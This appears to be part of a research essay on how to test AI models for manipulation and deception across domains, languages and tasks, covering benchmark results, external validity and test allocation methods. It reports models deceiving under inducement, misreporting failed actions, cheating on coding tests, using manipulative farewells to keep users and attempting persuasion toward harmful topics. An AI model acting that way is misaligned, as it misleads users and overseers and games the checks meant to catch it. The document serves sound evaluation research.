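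The most common tactic in the real apps, at 34% of manipulative replies, was complaining that the user was leaving too soon, but it was one of the two least effective in the experiment. Hinting at something still to come made up only 16%. Counting manipulative messages would therefore be a poor way to tell which app is best at keeping its users. This agrees with Akbulut and colleagues' finding that propensity is an unreliable guide to efficacy.

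### Whether models keep their rank between tasks

Experiments with people seldom include enough participants per model to compare models across several contexts. Tests without people can make these comparisons cheaply, but they measure only what the models do.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, gave nine models 1,532 tasks, each in two versions. The neutral version had only routine requirements, and the induced version added a reason to deceive, such as a reward, a threat or a reviewer who would check very little. The tasks came in three types. In tool-use tasks, the model had to report honestly on actions that might have failed, such as a download. In coding tasks, it could cheat on the tests. In long tasks, it received new facts that contradicted its earlier work. The researchers counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented facts the model had been given.

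Inducements increased deception in all 27 combinations of model and task type, by 8 to 97 percentage points. The models' ranking by deception was much less consistent across task types. Under inducement, DeepSeek V4-Pro was the most deceptive model in tool use (81%) but the second least deceptive in coding (22%). Claude Sonnet 5 was the most deceptive in coding (68%) but the third least deceptive in tool use (36%).

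The rank correlations below (1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders) come from the rates that Xu and colleagues published.

| Task types compared | Neutral version | Induced version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool use and coding | 0.38 | −0.13 |
| Tool use and long tasks | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Coding and long tasks | 0.75 | −0.30 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.08 |

The average under inducement is close to the 0.055 that Zaman and colleagues found across their own tasks when the instructions permitted manipulation. Without inducements, the models' ranking was considerably more consistent across tasks. This may be because models have a general tendency to misreport in many settings, while their response to pressure depends on the task.

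With nine models, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be unlikely to be due to chance, and only one of the six does. The long tasks also separate the models poorly under inducement, since five of the nine deceived more than 90% of the time. The comparison between tool use and coding doesn't have this problem, and it shows no sign that the models rank in a similar order in both.

Even within the same type of task, a neutral test can be a poor guide to an induced one. In the long tasks, Grok 4.5's rate rose from 3% without inducement to nearly 100% with it, moving it from the second-lowest rate to the highest. But a tester who combines several pressures to create a worst case may get a milder result than a single ordinary incentive would produce. When Xu and colleagues combined four kinds of inducement in tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 5 deceived 19% of the time, compared with 59%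 under an incentive alone, because it refused outright more often.

Two closely related models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, had similar rates on all three types of task, so a developer that has tested one model widely may learn something about a closely related one. The older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved quite differently.

### Whether the subject matters

In *DecepEval*, the subject seemed to matter less than the type of task. The rate of induced deception, averaged over the models, was 74% in medicine and 73% in both law and finance, but 37% in software engineering, where running the code can expose a false claim. The models could still rank differently in subjects with similar averages.

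*DeceptionBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, covered the economy, healthcare, education, social interaction and entertainment. *DECOR* (2026) used a version of it with human labels and 120 examples per domain. In entertainment, 66% of the responses were deceptive, compared with 38% to 49% in the other four domains. Those four are too close together to rank with confidence.

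Faults in the scenarios could account for some of these differences. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned AI, examined the benchmark's 150 scenarios and found that 27 had at least one version that left out a fact the model needed. In one, a client asks for help presenting a charitable donation certificate to a tax authority, but the prompt never says that the certificate is false, so a model that complies hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. If such gaps are more common in some domains than others, they will look like differences in the model's honesty.

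*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models tried to persuade a simulated user of 600 claims, from harmless opinions to incitement to serious crime. A summary by FAR.AI, the research organisation where four of the nine researchers work, reports that every model complied on the harmless topics (*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, 2025), so those topics can't be used to tell which model is safer. On the most ethically fraught topics, the relatively cautious Claude 4 Opus still tried to persuade the user in about 30% of cases. After the researchers told Google about their results, a newer version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to persuade on extreme topics, so even a result from the right context can go out of date within months.

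### Whether safety in English predicts safety in other languages

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) sent ten models 296 harmful requests in seven languages. Each request came with the address of a web page that would help with it. The model could refuse first by not fetching the page, and again when it wrote its answer.

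On average, the models fetched the page for 47% of the requests in English and 67% in the other six languages, and every model's average was higher in those languages than in English. The increase reflects more than a greater readiness to fetch pages. In a comparison of four commercial models, they fetched pages for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, a Nigerian language, but for harmful requests the rate rose from 39% in English to 73% in Igbo.

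The next table compares the models' ranking by harm rate in English with their ranking in each of the other languages, using the rates that Nawal and colleagues published. The harm rate is the share of answers that were harmful once the model had fetched the page.

| Language compared with English | Rank correlation, fetching the page | Rank correlation, harm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hindi | 0.93 | 0.81 |
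| Chinese | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Haitian Creole | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Swahili | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Lao | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Igbo | 0.87 | 0.02 |

The models kept much of their order across languages, except on the harm rate in Igbo. This is the best evidence among these experiments that a ranking can carry over. It makes some sense, because only the language of the request changed, whereas in the deception tests the whole task changed.

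The harm rates themselves carried over much less well. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, had the lowest rate of the ten in English, at 21%. Its rate in Chinese was still the second-lowest, but it was 49%, and in Igbo it was 77%. An English test can therefore help a tester guess which models will do worst in Chinese, but not how badly any of them will do.

A model may also have a low harm rate because it handles the language poorly. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, gave harmful answers 40% of the time in English and 11% in Swahili. When Nawal and colleagues had four small models answer in Chinese or Hindi and audited the harmless answers, they classed only 40% as real refusals. Another 52% cited trouble with the language or were unusable. A more fluent successor could give harmful answers where these models failed. The Igbo figures are less certain than the others because the automated judge's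 verdicts sometimes changed when the researchers translated the answers into English.

### Capability and the effects of training

Capability scores carry over much better than most of these results. They correlate strongly across benchmarks, so a model that outscores other models at mathematics will usually outscore them at coding and science too. If manipulation worked the same way, a developer could test it in one or two contexts and infer how the model would behave in the others.

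Persuasion behaves partly like a capability. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same conversational training, each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.8 percentage points of persuasion. Among models that had gone through their developers' own later training, they found no reliable relationship between size and persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this later training were 3.5 points apart, about twice the gain from a tenfold increase in computing power.

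Deception was even less closely related to capability. Xu and colleagues compared their results with scores on similar capability benchmarks. When models were induced to deceive, the more capable ones generally did so less often in tool use but slightly more often in coding. In the long tasks, GLM 5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol had similar capability scores, but one deceived 94% of the time and the other 48%. Strong correlations between capability scores therefore give little reason to expect harmful behaviour to carry over between contexts.

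Some training against bad behaviour carries over to very different situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' misbehaviour to about zero on a test in which they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well. Anthropic has separately reported improvement in other domains after training on relationship advice.

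Training on cases that closely resembled the test worked less well, improving the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. This is a reason to be suspicious of good results in a setting that a developer has trained on, because the improvement may not extend to other settings. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues. Training can carry over when it teaches reasons or general principles, but a developer can't assume that it has without testing in a setting unlike those used in training.

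### What simulated users cannot show

Simulated users are good for finding out what a model or product will say. De Freitas and colleagues used them to collect 1,200 farewells, and Kowal and colleagues used them to test persuasion towards crimes, which would be unethical to try on human participants. Gemini's higher rate of manipulative cues with simulated users suggests that even these results may depend on the simulation.

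Simulated users are much weaker evidence of what happens to a person. Kowal and colleagues argue that language models can't fully reproduce human susceptibility to persuasion, especially on contentious issues, so they counted persuasion attempts and ignored whether the simulated user was persuaded. De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of the farewells on real people. Among participants who replied to a manipulative goodbye, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely, with some reassuring the chatbot. A simulated user might write the same replies, but its extra messages wouldn't show that a person had lost time.

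A simulated user also can't show who would have the conversation in the first place, because it talks for as long as the tester tells it to. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants to discuss politics, and they doubt that people would volunteer for such long, fact-heavy exchanges outside the study.

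## What tests in some contexts can say about untested ones

However many contexts a developer tests, people will use the model in others. A test result has external validity if it still holds in those contexts. The standard definition, quoted in EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a network of political scientists, is that a causal relationship holds when the people, settings, treatments and outcomes vary. Most of the theory comes from trials of school programmes, medicines and development aid, where the "sites" are schools, hospitals or villages. When testing a general-purpose model, the sites are domains or countries.

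### When a result transfers

A test result transfers to an untested context only if the model's influence works through the same mechanism in both contexts. The tester also has to know how the contexts differ in moderators, the factors that change the size of the effect.

Suppose a model's advice changes the minds of 20% of novice investors and 5% of experienced ones, after subtracting the rate in a control group. In a test where half of the participants are novices, the average effect is 12.5%. If 80% of an investment app's customers are novices, the tester can predict a 17% effect among its customers without running another test. The prediction will be wrong if the app's novices react differently from those in the test, perhaps because they trust an app they pay for.

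This calculation works because the test included both novices and experienced investors. It can't predict results for companionship, because nobody in the test used the model for that. To make such a prediction, the tester would have to assume that the domain affects results only through factors they have measured, such as how hard the model's claims are to check and how lonely the users are. Randomly assigning participants to groups doesn't make this assumption true.

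Some evidence suggests that features of a setting matter more than features of the people in it for predicting results there. *From Local to Global* (Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii, 2019) used census data from around the world to test how well the results of a natural experiment on fertility predicted results elsewhere. Large-scale characteristics of each context reduced prediction errors more than small-scale ones did. Fertility is very different from chatbot use, but the finding is a reason to doubt that matching participants on age and income will be enough to predict results in an untested context.

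Predicting the direction of an effect requires weaker assumptions than predicting its size. A tester may be fairly confident that a model instructed to persuade will persuade some people in a new domain, but have no idea how many.

### Predicting a fourth domain from three

In the Google DeepMind experiment, the odds ratios for strengthened beliefs under explicit steering were 1.46 in policy, 4.76 in finance and 1.04 in health. If these three domains were a random sample of all domains, a prediction interval would give the range in which the odds ratio for one new domain would probably fall.

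The calculation uses logarithms, because an odds ratio of 2 and one of 0.5 are equally far from "no difference". The natural logarithms of the three odds ratios are 0.38, 1.56 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.80. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution across domains, the 95% prediction interval for a new domain, after k tested ones, is

mean ± t × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/k)

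Under the square root, the 1 allows for the new domain's distance from the mean, and the 1/k allows for error in the estimated mean. The multiplier t depends on the number of domains and is 4.30 for three domains (2 degrees of freedom). It is this large because three values estimate the spread poorly, and the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 5.

The interval is therefore 0.66 ± 3.97 on the log scale, or an odds ratio between about 0.04 and 100. This is so wide that the three results are almost no help in predicting the next domain. If the cards strengthened 17% of beliefs there, as they did in finance, the model's figure could be anything from under 1% to about 95%.

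The table shows how the interval would narrow if more domains had the same mean and standard deviation.

| Domains tested | 95% prediction interval for one new domain | 95% confidence interval for the average domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.04–100 | 0.27–14 |
| 5 | 0.17–22 | 0.72–5.2 |
| 10 | 0.29–13 | 1.1–3.4 |
| 20 | 0.35–11 | 1.3–2.8 |
| No limit | 0.40–9.2 | 1.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first ten domains. The prediction interval never gets narrower than 0.40 to 9.2, because the domains themselves differ that much. The estimate of the average keeps getting more precise, so extra domains are more useful for estimating total harm than for predicting harm in a particular domain.

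Recruiting more participants for the same three domains would hardly help, because sampling error within the domains accounts for about 2% of the variance between the three results. With unlimited participants, the expected standard deviation would fall from 0.80 to 0.79, and the interval would still run from 0.04 to 97. If Akbulut and colleagues had instead spread the same number of participants over ten domains, each result would have been noisier, but the interval would have narrowed to about 0.3 to 14.

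The interval also depends on the measure. The odds ratios for flipped beliefs (2.10, 3.44 and 1.42) are closer together and give a narrower interval of about 0.24 to 20, but this is still too wide to justify skipping a domain.

Nobody expects an odds ratio of 100, and a tester can include that knowledge in the calculation. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (Gechter, Hirano and colleagues, 2024) proposes a Bayesian method for choosing sites, which combines new results with evidence from earlier experiments. Earlier work on political persuasion, for example, would rule out the most extreme values here. The interval would be narrower, but mainly because of the earlier evidence, and a tester with different starting beliefs would get a different interval.

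### Methods for choosing sites

Tipton (2014), in *Stratified Sampling Using Cluster Analysis*, splits the average effect over all N sites into a tested and an untested part:

average effect = (n/N) × average in the n tested sites + (1 − n/N) × average in the others

If a developer tests three of 30 equally important domains, the untested ones make up 90% of the average across all 30. Any estimate of that average therefore depends mostly on how well the tested domains represent the untested ones.

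Hand-picked sites can be unrepresentative of the rest. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) explains that an estimate of the average effect is biased when a site's chance of inclusion is correlated with the effect there. Trials in American education, for instance, tend to take place in schools that are larger, more urban and more disadvantaged than average. A developer will probably overestimate average harm if it tests only the domains where it expects trouble, and underestimate it if it tests only the domains it has trained the model on.

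Tipton's method is designed to produce a sample that resembles the whole population in the factors that might change the effect. The researcher lists every site, uses cluster analysis to group similar sites into strata, then ranks the sites in each stratum by distance and picks from the ranking. The sample should match the population on the average of each factor, and preferably on its spread, in case the effect doesn't change linearly with the factor. The estimate is unbiased if the effect is the same throughout each stratum. Otherwise, the variation within strata limits how large the bias can be.

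Egami and Lee's synthetic purposive sampling picks sites so that a weighted average of them comes as close as possible to each site left out, with a penalty for using outlying sites, according to *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts* (Bouyamourn, 2025). The method limits the worst-case error of the predictions for individual sites if the effect changes smoothly with the measured factors.

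*Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that matches each site of interest to a single tested site. The researcher first sets a limit on how much the effect could differ between each pair of sites. The method then chooses the k test sites that minimize the sum of the limits between each site of interest and its nearest tested site.

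If the sites differ enough, this choice minimises worst-case regret, where regret is the loss from a wrong decision about where to adopt a policy. Averaging several tested sites would reduce the noise in a prediction, but it would also bring in results from less similar sites. When the possible differences are large compared with the noise, it is safer to predict from the most similar tested site alone. If the sites didn't differ at all, the best choice would be the sites that give the most precise results. Akbulut and colleagues' domains seem different enough. With samples the size of theirs, the limits would have to exceed about 0.17 on the log scale, and the gaps between the three domains were between 0.34 and 1.52.

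### An example with eight domains

The table below gives each domain two invented ratings from 1 to 10, one for how hard it is to check the model's claims and one for how emotionally involved the user is. The distance between two domains is the sum of the differences in their ratings. Investing and law, for example, are 1 + 1 = 2 apart. The developer can test only three domains. The last two columns compare domains like those in the Google DeepMind experiment with the k-median choice.

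| Domain | Hard to check | Emotional involvement | Distance if testing politics, investing and health | Distance if testing shopping, law and relationships |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Careers | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Investing | 7 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Law | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Health | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Politics | 5 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Relationships | 5 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Companionship | 6 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
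| Total | | | 20 | 13 |

The set of shopping, law and relationships has the smallest total of the 56 possible sets of three. Politics, investing and health are fairly similar on these ratings, so testing all three leaves shopping and companionship far from any tested domain.

The developer can also give some domains more weight. If companionship counts twice because harm there would be worse, the best set to test becomes careers, law and companionship. If an experiment on companionship would be too risky, the developer can rule out testing it but still count it among the domains that matter. The best set is then shopping, law and relationships again, with relationships as a proxy for companionship.

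Tipton's method would give a similar result. A natural grouping is shopping with careers, investing with law and health, and politics with relationships and companionship. Law and relationships are nearest the middle of their groups. Shopping and careers are equally good choices because they are the only two members of theirs.

Synthetic purposive sampling can work with domains that are further apart. On these ratings, politics is exactly a weighted average of shopping (one third), companionship (one half) and law (one sixth), so a tester could predict the result in politics by averaging the other three results with those weights. But shopping and companionship together may not reveal much about politics, and the prediction is exact only if the effect changes linearly with both ratings.

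The selection depends on the ratings, and with real data the methods can select entirely different contexts. Montiel Olea and colleagues applied k-median selection, synthetic purposive sampling and Gechter and colleagues' Bayesian method to 41 migration routes in Bangladesh, using 13 characteristics of each route. When set to select two routes each, the three methods selected six different ones.

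### How well the methods work

Bouyamourn compared the methods using data from 75 schools in Tennessee, where an experiment had measured the effect of smaller classes on test scores. He used each method to choose schools from a random 40, then made the other 35 more disadvantaged than they really were, to imitate a policy that reaches poorer schools than the trial did. The table shows the average error in the predicted effect, in test-score points, and the shift in disadvantage, in standard deviations.

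| Method | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k-median | 0.37 | 3.83 | 8.97 |
| Synthetic purposive sampling | 1.91 | 1.73 | 7.01 |
| Tipton's stratified selection | 2.38 | 1.38 | 6.42 |
| Random choice | 1.63 | 4.18 | 9.12 |
| Bouyamourn's own method | 0.40 | 1.22 | 2.61 |

The k-median method was the most accurate when nothing changed, but it was barely better than random choice after a large shift. Bouyamourn's method was the most robust to the shift, but it used advance information about which way the schools would shift.

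In a similar exercise on small loans in Moroccan villages, Tipton's method did worse than random choice even without a shift. After a large shift, none of the three older methods clearly beat random choice, so a developer can't rely on any of them to work well in every case. Using them still requires the tester to write down which contexts matter and why they might differ, which is useful even if the final choice is imperfect.

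### Estimating the share of unseen uses

All of these methods need a list of contexts, and some uses will be missing from it. To estimate how much use the list leaves out, a developer can apply a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The developer takes a random sample of conversations, sorts them by context and counts the contexts that appear exactly once. Dividing that count by the number of conversations in the sample gives the estimated share of all conversations that fall in contexts missing from the sample. If 120 contexts appear once among 10,000 sampled conversations, the estimate is 1.2%.

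This works because we can treat each sampled conversation as if it were new and check whether its context appears among the other 9,999. The context is missing from the others only if it appeared exactly once in the full sample. That is true for 120 of the 10,000 conversations, so a new conversation has roughly a 1.2% chance of belonging to an unseen context.

On a service with a billion conversations a week, a 1.2% share would be 12 million conversations. The estimate also doesn't measure how harmful those conversations are. If the harm rate were 0.1% in the contexts the developer has seen and 1% in the rest, the unseen contexts would account for about 11% of all harmful conversations. Their share of the total harm would be larger if each case were also more severe.

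The estimate depends on how finely the developer divides contexts. With only eight broad domains, none would appear just once, and the estimate would be zero. If every combination of domain, language and product counts as a separate context, the estimate could be much higher. The sample also has to come from all the use that the estimate is meant to cover. A sample from the developer's own chatbot can't show how much it misses of the use in other companies' products.

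### What a test without failures shows

If a tester runs n independent tests and finds no failures, the rule of three says the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. This is because the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ when the failure rate is p, and that chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. For example, 300 conversations without a failure give an upper limit of about 1%, and 3,000 give a limit of about 0.1%.

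The limit applies only to the mix of conversations that the tester sampled. Suppose a tester sampled 3,000 conversations in proportion to real use, 1% of which is about romance, and found no failures. Only about 30 of the conversations would be about romance, so the failure rate in that domain could still be almost 10%. The limit also doubles to 6/n if the judge detects only half of the failures.

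The same reasoning applies to the number of domains. If a model passes in three randomly chosen domains, it could still fail in up to 63% of all domains. This figure comes from the full formula because the shortcut 3/n is too rough for such a small number. To be 95% confident that a model fails in fewer than 10% of domains, a tester would need it to pass in 29 randomly chosen domains without a failure.

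### The objection that domains are neither random nor fixed

These calculations treat the tested domains as a random sample from a stable list. But Akbulut and colleagues deliberately chose high-stakes domains, and there is no official list to sample from. A tester could count finance as one domain or split it into pensions, shares and loans. People also keep finding new uses for models. A critic could reasonably conclude that an interval of 0.04 to 100 has no clear meaning.

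One reply is that the interval is still useful as a warning. If even a random sample of three domains would reveal so little about a fourth, a tester who claims to know more from three hand-picked domains has to explain what else supports the claim. A good theory of what makes people easy to manipulate could support it, but the three odds ratios alone are not enough.

A sample may not have to be random to be useful. *Sample representation in the social sciences* argues that insisting on randomness is unrealistic and gets in the way of improving imperfect samples, and it recommends judging samples with an explicit model instead. Tipton cites a count in which only 7 of 273 social experiments chose their sites at random. Random selection also offers little protection when there are few sites, since three domains drawn at random could easily all be alike. But judging samples with an explicit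 model requires knowing which factors matter. Nobody has yet established this for manipulation across many domains, so the tester's list of factors is partly guesswork.

To account for changes over time, Bouyamourn suggests naming the most worrying shift in advance and choosing sites that would still give a reasonable answer if it happened. For example, a developer that expects people to confide in its model more each year might test more emotional contexts than current use would justify. The results will be somewhat less accurate if the shift never comes, and this approach may not help if use changes in a different direction.

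A developer can also check how quickly its list of contexts is going out of date. If it estimated from its first sample that 1.2% of conversations fall in unseen contexts, about 1.2% of next month's conversations should fall in contexts missing from that sample. If 3% do, people have probably started using the model in new ways, and the developer should update its list before choosing what to test next.

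## How sampling theory divides a fixed number of tests among contexts

A developer that has chosen its contexts still has to decide how many tests to run in each. If its aim is to estimate total harm, it needs the expected harm per conversation:

H = sum over all contexts of w × p × s

Here w is a context's usage share, p is its harm rate, and s is its severity weight. The table applies the formula to three contexts, using invented figures.

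| Context | Usage share (w) | Harm rate (p) | Severity (s) | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 0.80 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0008 |
| Health | 0.15 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.0150 |
| Companionship | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.0250 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.0408 |

Companionship accounts for 5% of use but 61% of the expected harm, while coding accounts for 80% of use and 2% of the harm. Suppose the developer doesn't know the harm rates and can run at most 1,000 tests to estimate them. Each test is one conversation, which a judge classifies as harmful or harmless.

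### Testing in proportion to use

The simplest plan divides the tests in proportion to real use, with 800 in coding, 150 in health and 50 in companionship. The idea comes from software engineering, where Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, recommended guiding development and testing by an operational profile, a list of a system's functions with the probability of each. In an example from Musa (1999), fax calls make up 15% of a telephone product's operations.

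Testers who follow the profile tend to find the most frequent failures first and can read the failure rate in use directly from their results. Zhao (2026) argues for assessing language models this way in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, citing a classic study of nine IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years. Fixing 100 of these faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

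A good profile can be hard to get, however. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) object in *Proportional sampling strategy* that a profile is often unavailable for a new product, that use changes over time, and that different users use the same software differently. All three objections apply to general-purpose models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) had no real usage data, so it based its operational profile on the sizes of benchmark datasets. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) proposes giving each usage share as an interval that narrows as the usage log grows, and carrying that uncertainty into the final claim.

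A profile also leaves out how severe failures are. *Toward More Effective Testing for High Assurance Systems* cites a study of Space Shuttle avionics software in which rare events caused most of the serious failures that remained after thorough testing. Williams's tutorial on Musa's method, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, combines the profile with information about how critical each operation is.

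### The allocation that best estimates total harm

An estimate can reflect real use even if the tests are distributed differently. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, separates the mix of contexts an estimate describes from the mix the tester samples. A tester can run extra conversations about companionship and still count companionship as 5% of use when combining the results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends a similar weighting for existing benchmarks, because a 1% failure rate matters more in a common category than in a rare one.

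To find the best mix, start with the error in the estimate. After n tests in a context, the estimated harm rate has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The estimate of H multiplies that rate by w × s, so its variance is

sum over all contexts of w²s²p(1 − p)/n

One more test in a context reduces this sum by about w²s²p(1 − p)/n². If a test there costs c, the reduction per pound is that amount divided by c. The tester has spent the budget as well as possible when the last pound buys the same reduction in every context, since otherwise moving money between contexts would help. This happens when

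n is proportional to w × s × √(p(1 − p)) / √c

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who developed it in 1934. *Optimal test distributions for software failure cost estimation* (Gutjahr, 1995) similarly brought severity into software testing by deriving the mix of tests that best estimates the expected cost of failures.

With equal costs, the formula gives coding a score of 0.80 × 1 × 0.0316 = 0.025. Health scores 0.149 and companionship 0.109, for a total of 0.284, so coding gets about 9% of the tests. The next table compares this allocation with three simpler ones. The true value of H is 0.0408, and the standard error is the typical size of the sampling error in its estimate.

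| Rule | Coding | Health | Companionship | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to use | 800 | 150 | 50 | 0.0197 |
| In proportion to expected harm | 20 | 368 | 613 | 0.0106 |
| Equal numbers | 333 | 333 | 333 | 0.0102 |
| Best allocation | 89 | 526 | 384 | 0.0090 |

The best allocation more than halves the standard error compared with dividing tests in proportion to real use, which would need about 4,800 tests to reach the same precision. Giving each context the same number of tests is nearly as precise as the best allocation here and requires no knowledge of harm rates, but it would be much less precise if the list also had twenty contexts with hardly any use or harm.

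The tester must weight the results afterwards, because under the best allocation about 25 of the 1,000 conversations (2.5%) would be harmful, compared with only 0.48% in real use.

The formula divides each context's allocation by the square root of its cost per test, so differences in cost have a less than proportional effect. If a companionship test costs four times as much as a test in any other context, the ratio of companionship tests to other tests is half what it would be if all tests cost the same.

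For some measures of manipulation, the harm rate hardly affects the allocation either. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the share of people whose beliefs changed was between 17% and 65% in every group, so √(p(1 − p)) was between 0.38 and 0.50. If each participant costs the same, a tester who measures efficacy this way can divide participants roughly in proportion to w × s.

### How much depends on the severity weights

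Suppose the developer raises coding's severity from 1 to 10, perhaps because bad code can end up in software that many people use. The best allocation becomes 495 tests in coding, 292 in health and 213 in companionship. Coding now gets about half the tests, although it accounts for only 17% of the expected harm.

Whether the right number is 1 or 10 depends on how bad the developer thinks one kind of harm is compared with another, so no experiment can settle it. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends that developers declare and justify such judgements instead of treating them as technical defaults.

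The severity weights also affect the allocation more than the harm rates do. Overestimating a small harm rate tenfold roughly triples a context's score, because the formula takes a square root, while overestimating severity tenfold multiplies the score by ten.

Such an error can cancel the method's benefit. If the developer divides its tests on the assumption that coding's severity is 1, and later decides that it should have been 10, the standard error is 0.028, compared with 0.022 if it had tested in proportion to use. A cautious developer could calculate the allocation for several sets of weights and choose one that does reasonably well under all of them.

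### Random testing against partition testing

Software researchers have long debated whether dividing a program's inputs into groups helps testing at all. In partition testing, the tester divides the inputs into subdomains and runs tests from each. In random testing, the tester draws inputs at random from the whole set. Partition testing seems obviously better, and Chen and colleagues quote a 1979 textbook that called random testing "probably the poorest" method.

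Duran and Ntafos challenged this view in *An Evaluation of Random Testing* (1984), with simulations suggesting that random testing may often be more cost-effective. According to Chen and colleagues, partition testing found slightly more faults with the same number of tests, but the difference was too small to justify much work on the partition.

The mathematical explanation began with *Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991). As Chen and colleagues summarise the paper, partition testing works well when it groups failures into a subdomain where they make up a large share of the inputs. If a poor partition spreads failures thinly, a tester who neglects the subdomains that contain them can do far worse than random testing.

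Chen and Yu (1994) extended this analysis in *On the relationship between partition and random testing*. They showed that a tester who divides tests among subdomains in proportion to their size is at least as likely as a random tester to find a failure, wherever the failures are. Chen and colleagues report a later proof that no other way of dividing the tests guarantees this for every program.

The three contexts show how small the guaranteed gain can be. The table gives the chance that 100 tests find at least one harmful conversation, treating each context's share of usage as its size. In the last column, the harm rates for coding and companionship are swapped.

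| Rule | Original harm rates | Swapped harm rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random draws from real use | 38.2% | 98.6% |
| Exactly in proportion to use | 38.6% | 98.6% |
| Equal numbers | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Giving every context the same number of tests works much better than dividing tests in proportion to real use if the harm is concentrated in a small context, but worse if it is concentrated in a large one. The tester therefore has a good reason to depart from proportional division only if they know something about where the harm is.

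*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compared testing methods by how reliable a program was after the developer had fixed every failure found, because finding a failure is useful to a developer only if fixing it makes the program more reliable. The paper contrasted operational testing, which copies real use, with debug testing, which uses inputs chosen to expose failures.

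In one example, a program has one common fault, which affects 1% of uses, and five rare ones, which affect 0.1% each. The operational tester runs six tests drawn from real use. The debug tester runs one test in each of six subdomains, with a 50% chance of catching each rare fault and a 1% chance of catching the common one. The debug tester has a 97% chance of finding at least one fault, compared with 9% for the operational tester. But the debug tester has only a 4% chance of bringing the program's failure rate down from 1.5% to the target of 1%, compared with 6% for the operational tester.

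If the debug tester were certain to catch every rare fault, the program would always reach the target. Debug testing therefore works better when the tester has very good intuition about where the important failures are, but operational testing can still work better when that intuition is only fairly good. Frankl and colleagues measured importance only by how often a failure occurs, but they note that a tester could apply the same analysis separately to each level of severity.

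### Finding failures and bounding the worst case

A tester who only wants to find harmful conversations can ignore the usage shares. Each test finds one with probability p, so all 1,000 tests should go to companionship, where p is highest. They would find about 50 harmful conversations there. Testing in proportion to use would find about five. The next table shows how the split changes with the tester's aim.

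| Aim | Coding | Health | Companionship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate total harm | 89 | 526 | 384 |
| Find the most harmful conversations | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Set the same limit on the harm rate everywhere | 333 | 333 | 333 |
| Set the same limit on severity × harm rate everywhere | 48 | 476 | 476 |

The last two rows bound the worst case. If 333 tests in a context find no harm, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.9% on the harm rate there. A context with ten times the severity needs ten times as many tests that find no harm to give the same limit on severity × harm rate. Neither calculation uses the usage shares, because a person in a rare context faces the same risk per conversation however few others use the model that way.

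Chen and colleagues describe another worst-case method, for testers who know nothing about where the failures are. It starts with one test in every subdomain, then repeatedly adds a test to the subdomain with the fewest tests relative to its size. If the total number of failure points is small enough, this maximises the expected number of failures found when the failures are in the least favourable places. If size is measured by share of use, the allocation is close to testing in proportion to use. Testers who plan for the worst case can therefore choose quite different allocations, depending on whether they mean the most dangerous context or the least favourable placement of failures.

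In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) applied the search for failures to 824 recorded trials of a GPT-4o airline agent on 70 scenarios. They gave each scenario an impact score from 1 for a read-only request to 5 for an irreversible action. Their method chose each trial using the impact score, features of the scenario and the failures found so far. With 50 trials, it found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a tester with perfect foresight could have found, while spreading the trials evenly found 25%. With 700 trials, the figures were nearly 100% and 81%.

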